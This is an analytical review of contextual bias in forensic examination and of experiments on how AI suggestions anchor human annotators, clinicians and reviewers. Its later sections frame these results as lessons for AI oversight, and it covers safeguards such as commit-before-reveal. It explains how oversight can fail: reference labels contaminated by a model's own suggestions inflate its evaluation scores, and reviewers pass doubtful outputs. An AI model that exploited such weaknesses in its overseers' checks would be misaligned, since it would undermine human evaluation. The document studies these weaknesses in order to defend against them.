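Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used evidence from a real gang rape case. One of the attackers had named other men in a plea bargain for a lighter sentence, but state law did not admit his testimony without corroboration. The original analysts, who knew about the plea bargain, reported that one of the named men could not be excluded as a contributor to a DNA mixture from several people. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 outside analysts without telling them about the plea bargain. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original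 report.

The study is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears, because nobody had randomly assigned analysts to hear about the plea bargain. The 17 other analysts all worked in one laboratory under the same guidelines and still disagreed, so the original analysts might have reached their minority view without knowing about the plea bargain. The study is better evidence that DNA mixtures leave room for judgment, which context could affect.

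The research has since grown. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko of 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list experiments and field studies in which a suspect's confession, a criminal record or another examiner's opinion influenced experts or trainees. But they chose studies that had found an effect, so their list cannot show how often context makes no difference. Dror and Hampikian note that context matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and least when the answer is clear.

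Recent work also covers computer searches like the one that first pointed to Mayfield. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. The candidates were randomly assigned either similarity scores, supposedly from the software, or claims about past crimes. Participants thought the candidates with high scores or similar past crimes looked more like the perpetrator, even though the random information was not evidence of a match.

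### Evidence first, suspect later

A DNA profile appears on a chart as a series of peaks, which represent alleles, the variants a person carries at particular places in the genome. When a sample is small, degraded or mixed, a faint peak may be a real allele or just noise, and the test may miss some alleles. An analyst who knows the suspect's profile can, in good faith, accept the faint peaks that fit it and explain away the ones that are missing.

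Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a fixed order of work to prevent such circular reasoning:

1. The analyst lists the alleles in the crime-scene sample, estimates how many people contributed to it, and judges how likely it is that the test missed something.
2. She records which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. She sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there anyway, such as the victim, and updates her record.
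4. The laboratory calculates how common the profiles that would count as a match are in the population.
5. She sees the suspects' profiles and compares them with what she has recorded.

By the last step, the analyst has recorded the criteria for a match without knowing whom they would implicate. Krane and colleagues argue that laboratories can work this way because they already interpret samples without a suspect when they search a database.

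Their procedure let the analyst revise her first reading as often as she liked after seeing the suspect's profile, if she documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes the bias easier to see but does not prevent it. Their version, Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU), also starts with the trace, the material from the crime scene. The examiner documents her analysis of the trace and her confidence in each judgment before she sees the reference sample from the suspect. After that, she can change her analysis only within limits.

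Dror and colleagues suggest several limits on how an examiner may revise her analysis of a trace after seeing the reference sample. A laboratory could cap the proportion of judgments she may change, or let her add to her analysis but not delete anything. It could also let her revise tentative judgments fairly easily, but forbid changes to confident ones or require a second examiner to review them. If she was unsure about much of the trace, several examiners could analyse it separately and agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference. They stop short of banning all changes because the reference sample sometimes reveals a real oversight.

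### Ranking everything in the case file

Both procedures were designed for comparing one sample with another, but a pathologist or crime-scene investigator often has no single reference sample to hold back. In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka published LSU-Expanded (LSU-E), which applies to any kind of information. It ranks each item by its biasing power (how strongly it pushes an examiner towards a particular conclusion), its objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who is reading it) and its relevance (how essential it is to the examiner's task). The examiner starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant material, and should not see irrelevant material at all.

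*Operation makalu air crash* applies the criteria to identifying crash victims by their teeth. A photograph of the teeth is more objective than a chart someone has filled in, and records of fillings are more relevant than a history of gum disease. Telling the examiner in advance about a gap in a missing person's front teeth would bias her, because she might then look for it. For ordinary police work, *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) recommends that detectives watch camera footage before they read witness statements.

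Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned LSU-E into a worksheet. For each item, a member of staff enters what it is and where it came from, then rates its biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance from 1 to 5. Low numbers are better on all three scales. The worksheet also has space for the reasons behind the ratings and for a plan to limit the item's influence. Applied to the Mayfield case, with the ratings they suggest for each general type of information, it would look roughly like this:

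| Item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the investigation | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse and document it before anything else |
| Ranked list from the database | 4 | 4 | 3 | Shuffle the candidates and reveal the ranking later |
| Mayfield's own prints | 4 | 4 | 1 | Show them after the first analysis is on file |
| Watch-list entry and religion | 4 | 4 | 5 | Keep them from the examiner |
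| First examiner's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 | Keep it from the examiner who verifies the match |

The examiner analyzes the print first because it does not itself point to anyone, and because people can interpret a poor print differently, which may raise its subjectivity rating to 5. The database list is harder to handle because the examiner needs the candidates, but their ranking shows her which one the software rated the closest match. The suggested solution is for a colleague to run the search and put the candidates in random order. The examiner compares them and records her decision before seeing the ranking and similarity scores. If she then changes her mind, she has to document and justify the change.

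Mayfield's prints score 1 for irrelevance because no comparison is possible without them. They are still suggestive when they are the only prints the examiner compares with the trace. An evidence lineup, in which the examiner compares the trace with prints from several people, would reduce their score for biasing power to about 2. Quigley-McBride and colleagues attribute this to examiners becoming more conservative, which means they require stronger evidence to declare a match but don't necessarily get better at distinguishing matches from non-matches.

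A laboratory could set cut-offs and withhold anything rated above them, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues propose no values because cases and disciplines vary so much. They filled in the Mayfield worksheet knowing how the case had ended, so it is a useful illustration of the method but not evidence that staff in 2004 would have rated the items the same way or avoided the error.

### Who gets to see the whole file

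In the case-manager model, a case manager reads the file, talks to the police, and gives the examiner only the information she needs for her analysis. Krane and colleagues would also let the case manager decide which items to test and how, and supervise the laboratory work until there is a DNA profile to interpret. The analyst who interprets the profile doesn't know about any confession or the suspect's history. Because the arrangement fails if the manager accidentally reveals this information, they also suggest an information firewall between the two roles.

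In blind re-examination, the first examiner is fully informed, and a second examiner who has not seen the biasing information repeats the key judgments. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) considered this method alongside case managers and sequential unmasking for bloodstain and handwriting analysis. Re-examination seems particularly suitable for bloodstains, because an analyst who works at the scene can hardly avoid learning what happened there.

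In blind re-examination, unlike ordinary verification, the second examiner cannot defer to the first, just as an officer in a double-blind lineup cannot steer a witness towards the suspect without knowing who the suspect is. Agreement between the examiners is therefore stronger evidence than it was in the Mayfield case, though they may still make the same error if the print itself is misleading. When they disagree, the laboratory learns that it has a problem, but not which of them is right. Some disagreements will be random, because if one expert can reverse herself on 10% of prints, two experts will sometimes differ without any bias.

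### What practitioners object to

The earliest objection to the 2008 proposal was that nobody had shown bias was a problem. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, replied that the incidence of bias in DNA analysis was unknown, so laboratories that adopted the procedure would not know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues answered with studies from other forensic fields. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, reviewed those studies and found that several had used students as subjects. One of the few large studies, of 180 mental health experts who assessed insanity pleas, had found no significant bias. Ostrum wanted more research before laboratories changed anything, because an untested remedy might do more harm than the original problem.

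Krane and colleagues replied that some of the "students" were already qualified examiners who were studying part-time. They added that expectations influence human observers in every field where psychologists have looked, and saw no reason for forensic scientists to be exempt. They also thought it unreasonable to wait when the procedure had "virtually no cost". The general argument is persuasive, but the claim about cost is doubtful. They had written in their own letter that laboratories might eventually need to reorganise. A case manager takes up staff time, a shuffled database search needs a second person, and blind re-examination means doing part of the work twice. This would be hardest for a small laboratory, and neither side gave figures for the expense or delay.

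Examiners also fear losing information they need. A speaker at the 2010 meeting of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences attributed some of the resistance to this fear and replied that nobody wanted to withhold what a proper analysis requires. For instance, a DNA analyst may need to know what surface a stain was on, because the surface can determine how to extract the DNA. This reply works well when everyone agrees on what the analysis requires.

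The pathologist who performed George Floyd's autopsy in 2020 waited until afterwards to watch the widely seen video of a police officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, saying that he wanted to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re*, object that an investigation of a sudden death in custody should start with the circumstances. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease but no clear airway injury, so someone who saw only the body might have given too little weight to the restraint.

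They suggest a different check, imagining the same events with different people. Suppose a muscular Black man kneels on the neck of a handcuffed white woman until she stops moving, and she has prescribed fentanyl in her blood. If an examiner would call that death a homicide but hesitates to say the same of Floyd's, the problem is the effect of the identities on her verdict, not the video. The check could help sort biasing details from necessary ones, but it relies on the examiner judging honestly and accurately what she would have concluded.

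In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged the manner of death in cases with a single gunshot wound, and they relied more on the context than on the autopsy. Those who saw the autopsy first changed their conclusions when the context pointed to a different one. The context did not necessarily contaminate their judgment, because a single wound often cannot distinguish suicide from homicide and the context may be better evidence.

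An examiner who uses contextual information may be right more often if that information is often correct. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) discusses this argument and a reply by William Thompson, whose modelling suggests that context can lead examiners to accept weaker evidence of a match and so increase wrongful convictions. Part of the problem is double counting. Suppose a fingerprint comparison and a confession are independent, and each should multiply the odds that a suspect is guilty by 10. A jury that hears both should multiply the odds by 100. But if the examiner has already counted the confession, so that her report alone multiplies the odds by 100, a jury that counts it again will multiply them by 1,000. Her report would be more accurate on average, provided that most confessions are true, but the jury would be far too confident. If the confession is false, the error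 also reappears in what looks like independent physical evidence.

The confession is relevant to guilt but not to whether two prints match, so the fingerprint examiner should leave it out. Task-relevance depends on the question she has to answer and on who will combine her answer with other evidence. The pathologist's task is broader, so the same rule may not suit both.

### Do the procedures make verdicts more accurate?

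The most encouraging experiment, and one of the oldest, is Miller's from 1984, which Krane and colleagues recount. Miller gave three forged cheques to 12 trained or qualified document examiners. Six of them received handwriting from a single suspect, along with biasing information about the case. Four wrongly concluded that the suspect had written the signatures, one reached no conclusion, and one was right. The other six received handwriting from three people and no biasing information, and all six correctly excluded everyone. Because Miller knew the right answers, the experiment measured accuracy. But the groups were small, and either the missing context or the extra handwriting samples could have helped the second group.

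Changing only the order of information has worked less well. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 people, mostly without relevant experience, to assess a fictional man convicted of rape. Participants applied a standard tool that predicts reoffending from facts such as age and criminal record, then said whether they would rate his risk above or below its score. The tool rated his risk below average. Some participants also read details that the tool doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. The score was rejected by 48% of those who never saw these details and 76% of those who saw them at the start. Of those who saw them only after applying the tool, 72% departed from its score, nearly always upwards. The data were about 7.5 times more likely if the order made no difference than if delaying the details helped, although this ratio fell to 2.75 when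 people who had misapplied the tool were excluded.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would withhold irrelevant details altogether, and in this experiment people who never saw those details did stay closer to the score. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, replied that forensic psychologists often have little guidance on what is relevant and so use details they should ignore. They agreed that their experiment had tested only the order of information, whereas LSU-E also includes other steps, such as documenting every change of mind. The experiment also did not measure accuracy, because the man being assessed was fictional and so had no true rate of reoffending.

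The result makes sense if sequencing protects only the first judgment. Participants applied the tool without the irrelevant details, then learned them before giving a final opinion. A laboratory that reports only the final opinion may gain little from controlling the order in which the examiner reads the file. If it also reports the first opinion, a court can at least see what she concluded from the trace alone. The 2015 proposal's limits on later changes matter for the same reason, though they still need to be tested separately.

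The evidence does not support the broad claim, made in CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from the research centre that funded the worksheet, that LSU-E is effective at any point in an analyst's work. *Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) recommends LSU-E for forensic mental health, but cites a systematic review that found many studies of bias in that field and few of effective remedies.

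LSU-E also aims to make examiners more consistent, which would be easier to demonstrate. If examiners see the same items in the same order, they should agree more often, and the record should show where they diverged. Agreement is useful to a laboratory, but examiners who follow the same procedure can still make the same mistake. To measure accuracy, researchers have to give examiners samples whose true source is known and compare their errors with and without the procedure. Courts may give weight to the procedure before such tests are done. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when they heard that the expert had followed procedures to limit bias.

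## How far does an AI's answer move the person checking it?

Researchers have measured how AI suggestions change the judgments of people who label text, read medical images or check figures. Most of these people used an AI to help them judge something else, such as a tissue sample, and only some had to decide whether the AI was right. These experiments are closer to AI oversight than the research on witnesses and forensic examiners is, but few reproduce an overseer's job exactly.

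### Labels that drift towards the model

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main part of the experiment used 200 excerpts of people in New York talking about vaccines and life during COVID-19. Annotators had a list of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, and ticked the ones that applied. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three ticked it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list labelled as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. A further group saw a plain list from another model, Llama 3.1.

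Among annotators who didn't see GPT-4's suggested themes, majorities chose only 40% of them. Among those who did, majorities chose between 81% and 87%. The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers. They did about as well as the others on simple comprehension checks, so they had not just stopped reading.

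The shift was large enough to change a researcher's conclusions about the community. Without help, annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest of the personal motivations on the list. Annotators who saw GPT-4's plain list found 19, which tied data for second most common.

These themes are open to interpretation, so nobody knows the correct labels. GPT-4 may have noticed themes that people had overlooked, so the experiment shows a strong influence but not how much of it was contamination. Annotators who knew the community or the subject well might also have disagreed with the model more often.

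### When suggestions become the answer key

Developers often score a model by comparing its labels with people's. If those people have seen the model's labels, the comparison is partly between the model and itself. The usual score, called F1, runs from 0 (no labels in common) to 1 (identical labels):

F1 = 2 × labels in common ÷ (labels from the model + labels from people).

Suppose that people working alone apply a theme to 20 of 100 excerpts. Model A applies it to 30, including 10 of those 20, so its score is 2 × 10 ÷ (30 + 20) = 0.40. A second group then labels the same excerpts with model A's answers in view. They apply the theme to all 10 excerpts that both the first group and the model had chosen, 15 of the 20 that only the model had chosen, and 6 of the 10 that only the first group had chosen. That makes 31 excerpts, 25 of which match the model's. The model's score is now 2 × 25 ÷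 (30 + 31) = 0.82, although its answers haven't changed.

As a result, a better model can score lower than a worse one. Suppose model B applies the theme to 20 excerpts, and the people who worked alone also applied it to 16 of those, which gives the model a score of 0.80. If the second group applied the theme to only 13 of the 20, model B's score against that group's labels is 0.51. A developer who used the second group's labels to choose between the models would pick the worse one.

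In the experiment, GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 against the labels of unassisted people to 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, and Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For one theme, trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Llama's labels also matched GPT-4's (0.62) better than either model's matched those of unassisted people. Labels influenced by one model may therefore inflate other models' scores too.

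This contaminates the evaluation itself, so it also affects overseers who never see a suggestion. Someone deciding whether to release a model, for example, may read only its score. The usual quality check would not reveal the problem either, because researchers tend to treat agreement among annotators as a sign that labels are reliable, and suggestions can raise agreement. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's experiment, all five unassisted annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes. With suggestions, the figure was between 28% and 38%.

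*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes an evaluation tool with the same arrangement. The tool shows human reviewers labels suggested by a language model acting as a judge, and the reviewers' labels then become the trusted reference for deciding which AI judges are good enough to use. To reduce automation bias, reviewers have to select a label themselves and cannot just approve or reject the judge's. That may help, but the crowdworkers who saw plain lists of suggestions also had to select every label themselves, and they still adopted most of GPT-4's. A team using such a tool could check for inflated scores by having some reviewers label the same responses without seeing the judge's labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text in several languages, avoids the problem by revealing the model's labels only after annotators have recorded their own.

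### How much weight experts give to an AI

Rosbach and colleagues studied experts rather than crowdworkers. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Each participant assessed 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, assessed them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, a countdown limited them to ten seconds.

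The average weight of advice was 0.51, so the experts' final estimates reflected the AI's answers about as much as their own first answers. The weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The AI also made the experts more accurate, reducing their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To count flips, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The 560 assessments with AI included 38 harmful flips and 29 helpful ones. Time pressure didn't make harmful flips more frequent (19 with the countdown and 19 without), but it seemed to make them worse. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure, compared with 19 otherwise. This difference is uncertain because there were so few cases.

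Giving advice a weight of about one half can be reasonable. It is more worrying that experts gave a weight of about 0.30 to advice that was worse than their own first estimate. They gave better advice a weight of 0.74, so they could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent.

All of these figures may overstate the AI's influence, because no group made a second estimate without the AI. Experts would have changed some of their answers anyway, as fingerprint examiners sometimes do. The 0.51 figure also comes from a version of the weight of advice that ignores direction. If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and she then changes her estimate to 30%, the standard formula gives −0.5, because she moved away from the advice. The other version gives 0.25, so it counts even random changes as reliance on the AI. A separate statistical model that accounts for direction gave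 a weight of 0.44.

That model still can't separate the AI's influence from the benefit of a second look. An expert whose first estimate was unusually poor would probably do better the second time without help, and so move closer to an accurate AI's answer. This could also explain part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.30. A control group that assessed the images twice without the AI would show how much.

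### Equal accuracy, different errors

Average accuracy can stay the same while the criterion shifts, so a study that measures only accuracy may miss an AI's influence. Benk and Miller found such a shift in their word-puzzle experiment, which compared several forms of help from GPT-4. The help was right 70% of the time. One group saw only a recommendation, another also saw an explanation with signs of how uncertain the AI was, and a third saw the recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fourth group had such tools but no recommendation, and a control group had no AI.

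Accuracy was about the same in all five groups, but the three that saw an AI recommendation accepted themes on less evidence. Their criterion for accepting a theme was lower than the control group's by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 with a recommendation and the exploration tools. Exploring the evidence therefore did little to prevent this shift when people could also see the AI's answer.

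The shift also grew during the experiment. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Between the two halves, the criterion fell significantly in the group that saw only recommendations and in the group that also saw explanations, but not among people without recommendations. People who had only the exploration tools took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only the recommendation. Participants were members of the public, and the measured "expertise" was knowledge relevant to word puzzles, so professional reviewers might respond differently.

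*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task. Participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice. When the interface showed more information about the advice, participants agreed with it more often but got no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. If an AI is usually right, people who agree with it more often will become more accurate on average, and evaluators could mistake this for better oversight.

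### Evidence of a weaker pull

Not every study found that suggestions moved people far. In a pilot by Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*), 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and labelled each one as normal or abnormal (crimes and accidents, for example). Each volunteer labelled five videos with suggested segments and five without. The suggestions cut the average time per video by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds.

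The volunteers also agreed with one another more when they had suggestions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without. Their labels matched the human consensus about equally well in both cases, at 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without, so the suggestions probably did not pull them far from ordinary human judgment.

However, the consensus is a weak benchmark, because it combined the labels of all six people who had worked on each video, and three of them had seen the suggestions. Any shift in their labels would also have shifted the consensus. This is a milder form of the problem with GPT-4's inflated scores. An earlier version of the paper, *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the suggestions "do not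 distort user judgment". The later version reports only that there was no "observed large aggregate shift", which fits the evidence better.

The extra agreement is also hard to interpret. The researchers think the suggestions improved the work by reducing random variation in where people placed the boundaries between segments. But agreement would also rise if the suggestions pulled everyone towards the model's answer. Still, the volunteers had to watch each video in full before dividing it up, and to copy a suggested segment into their own workspace before using it. Either rule may have kept them more independent than the crowdworkers who labelled conversations, though the pilot did not test this.

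Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on questions closer to AI oversight, including whether someone in a conversation was being deceptive. On the questions where the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy on the 122 questions in the final analysis rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's own answer was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

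Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, since the suggestions didn't help people where the AI most needed correcting. But wrong suggestions didn't lower average accuracy either, perhaps because people rarely knew the answers on their own, so there were few correct verdicts to overturn. The AI's second answer was also sometimes right when its first was wrong, which could have offset some changes from correct to incorrect verdicts. Even in those cases, participants tended to fixate on the first answer.

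The smallest effect was in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), a trial with 186 medical students. The students read three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each. They then read what they believed was ChatGPT's argument for the other diagnosis and could change their answer. They changed only about 15% of their answers.

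The trial reports this as a weight of advice of 0.15, half the usual average. The comparison is misleading because students choosing between two diagnoses could only switch or keep their answer, not move part of the way. The figure is therefore the share of answers that changed, and it doesn't measure how many students became less sure. The students had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's argument, whereas none of the crowdworkers labelling conversations had committed to an answer first.

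### What strengthens or weakens the pull

The largest experiment on these questions is also the closest to everyday oversight. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States ten tables from company reports. A figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, "according to the AI", appeared above each table, and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They varied three things at random and scored participants on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

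The first was the accuracy of the early suggestions. Half of the participants saw three correct figures first, and the other half saw three wrong ones. This had no noticeable effect on how people judged the remaining seven figures. Perhaps they checked each table afresh, or three examples were too few to change what they already thought of AI.

The second was effort. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to say that it was wrong. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for other factors. As with the word puzzles, the main change was in how readily people accepted an answer.

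Whether that is harmful depends on which mistakes matter more. An overseer who must write a long justification for failing a run, but can pass it with one click, has a reason to pass doubtful runs. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person look for errors and another fix them.

The third was a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, that some participants could earn by being among the most accurate 10%. It made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best.

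Attitudes to AI mattered more than any of these. People who had expressed favourable views of AI and automation in an earlier survey missed more errors than sceptics and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 participants had taken the survey, and nobody can assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Beck and colleagues still point out that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems.

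Participants caught far fewer of the errors that were hard to check. They caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. All participants saw AI suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these errors they would have made on their own, and the misses cannot all be counted as contamination.

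Wrong answers from an AI sway experienced people too, though less than inexperienced ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When they were wrong, the least experienced radiologists got 19.8% right and the most experienced got 45.5%. No group received bad suggestions at the start, so the experiment can't show whether the early correct ones made the radiologists more likely to follow the wrong ones.

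Other studies also found smaller effects in experienced people. More experienced pathologists gave the AI's estimates less weight. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong in 66% of cases and crowdworkers in 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI's only explanation was written reasoning. Knowledge did not keep people's criterion from shifting in the word puzzles either.

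A persuasive explanation can do more harm than good when the AI's advice may be wrong. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

### Do warnings help?

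Warnings roughly halved the effect of misinformation on witnesses, and AI companies already put general warnings on their products. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends disclaimers and small obstacles, such as an extra click, to slow people down at critical points. In the experiment with emissions tables, people rejected answers less often when doing so took an extra step, which suggests that the placement of such obstacles matters. Adding a step before people accept an answer might encourage them to check it.

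Kıyak and colleagues showed half of their students a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. These students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for students who saw no notice. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, because the results were compatible with the notice either halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. The students were also so reluctant to follow ChatGPT that a warning could make little difference. It might do more for people who usually defer to AI.

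Crowdworkers who were told that their suggested themes came from AI still adopted most of them, much like those who had not been told. Trained people also seem vulnerable. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given a version without them. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

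A warning could also make reviewers more suspicious of every answer without helping them find the wrong ones, just as New Jersey's jury instruction made jurors more suspicious of eyewitnesses without helping them spot the mistaken ones. The disclaimer trial could not have detected this because each case fitted both diagnoses, so neither keeping an answer nor changing it was an error. To find out whether a warning improves judgment, researchers would have to give warned and unwarned reviewers a mixture of right and wrong AI answers, and compare how many of each kind the two groups accept.

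## Does it help to judge first and see the AI's answer afterwards?

Commit before reveal means that a reviewer records her verdict and her confidence before she sees the AI's answer. Forensic laboratories apply the same rule to crime-scene evidence in Linear Sequential Unmasking. Of their safeguards, this rule is the easiest to use in AI oversight, because it needs no extra staff and often only a small change to the software that displays the work. Researchers have also tested it on people who work with AI, but most of these people were again using the AI as an adviser rather than overseeing it.

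### What changes when people answer first

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's assessment together with each X-ray. The other eight gave a provisional answer, then saw the assessment and could change their answer. Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The gap is small partly because most findings are absent from most X-rays. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

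The flag appeared whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%, so comparing X-rays just below and just above that threshold helps to isolate the flag's influence. Among radiologists who saw the assessment at once, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. They had given nearly all of those answers before any flag appeared, so most of their 15-point rise must reflect real differences between the X-rays. Subtracting it from the other group's 28-point rise leaves about 13 points that the flag probably caused.

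Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment at once were about as accurate (91%) as those who answered first (90%). On the findings with the most reliable answers, those who saw it at once did better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image.

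Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found larger differences among crowdworkers. They tested cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface to make people think before they accept an answer. The 199 participants in the analysis looked at photographs of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice immediately, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

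On the meals that the AI got wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% when they saw its advice immediately, and 27% when they used one of the forcing designs. Forcing therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy. Over all the meals, people did about equally well with forcing (57%) and without it (56%), so forcing probably made them less accurate when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is any better than a pause.

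To find out which verdict judging first protects, researchers need people's answers both before and after they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) collected both in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read testimony about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI also assessed the defendants and was wrong about the last one. Of the people who judged that defendant before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But for the two defendants whom the AI assessed correctly, 35% of those who judged first got both right, compared with 63% of those who had seen the AI's assessments.

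The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Now only 43% gave the right answer, not significantly better than the 34% in the group that saw the assessment from the start. Few people in either group accepted the AI's answer (10 of the 74 who judged first and 15 of the other 76). Since there were only three options, 32 people in the first group and 35 in the second must have chosen "medium", so the AI's error left more people unsure than it convinced. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* overstates the result by citing this experiment as evidence of blind agreement with AI.

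A preregistered second experiment with 260 people used nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who judged first gave an average probability of guilt of 18, compared with 28 among people who had already seen the AI's assessment. The groups did not differ significantly when the AI was right. Once everyone had seen the AI's assessments, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others were right about all three of its errors. Judging first had again protected people's first verdicts from the AI's errors, but not their final ones. This fits the forensic experiment on reoffending risk, where delaying irrelevant details barely changed people's final opinions. Committing to a verdict early might make people more receptive to what they read next, as early recall sometimes does with witnesses, but neither experiment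 could show this.

Order can also matter when nobody has to commit to an answer. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) asked 289 people for eight estimates, such as the length of the Mississippi. Everyone read background information and saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, either before or after the information. The researchers scored estimates on an index where 0 means the estimate equals the misleading number and 1 means it is as far from that number as the truth is. The average was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came last, so showing the number last reduced its influence but did not eliminate it.

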